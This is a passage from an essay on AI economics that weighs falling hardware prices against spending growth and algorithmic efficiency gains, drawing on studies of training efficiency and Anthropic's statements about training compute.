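Astral Codex Ten concludes that "Moore's Law didn't end up mattering very much", in answer to the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's whole model depended on Moore's law continuing. Both can be right, because the importance of hardware prices depends on the period. Cotra forecasts that the price of compute will halve ten times from 2025 to 2050, a thousandfold fall, while spending could grow only about 300-fold from $1 billion before reaching 1% of US GDP. Cheaper hardware would then supply more than half of the growth in compute. If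 AI becomes transformative around 2030, as Crox's corrected version of a similar model suggests, most of the progress will have come from bigger budgets and better algorithms, because hardware prices will have had little time to fall.

### The cost of the same capability

All the prices so far are for a fixed number of operations. A developer who wants a model of a certain quality can also use a better algorithm and perform fewer operations. Epoch AI defines software progress this way, as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The two kinds of progress multiply:

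cost of a capability = operations needed × price per operation

Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given quality threefold each year, the rate in the 2026 review. Three years from now, matching the quality of today's $1 billion run would cost about $37 million if hardware performance per dollar stalled, or $11 million if it grew 49% a year.

Prices for running models show a similar split. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, examines open-weight models, whose prices stay close to cost because anyone can host them and compete. For the best-value models on a test of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by a 1.43-fold yearly gain in hardware leaves a 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms. Yet the price of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new model was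 larger or did more reasoning. These are prices for running models, but training with reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, so rising running costs probably raise training costs too.

Algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same quality. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after including other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small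 scale.

Much of the missing gain appeared only at higher levels of compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to reach modest quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher quality. Extending this trend to 2023 compute levels gives a gain of several hundredfold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the progress that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

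A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a gain of less than 100-fold is at most 52% a year. If training runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress might be closer to the lower rate. A hardware stall combined with a spending limit would then slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in the computing power used for training. The evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation.

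Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the effect with an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Comparing a new algorithm with a very old one at today's scale therefore counts the growth in compute as algorithmic progress. But Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, when scale has changed little, so their measurements should exaggerate progress only slightly. He wants the companies to publish data that would settle the question.

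Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some used far fewer and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

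A run of 10²⁶ operations costs only about $69 million. This weakens the argument that better models always need much larger runs and casts some doubt on the fivefold growth trend, which relies on outside estimates when companies keep their training compute secret.

The price of compute still matters even if final training runs are cheap. A $69 million run is only 0.7% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a fixed research budget will pay for about seven times as many experiments of the same size in five years, compared with only 1.6 times as many if it grows 10% a year.
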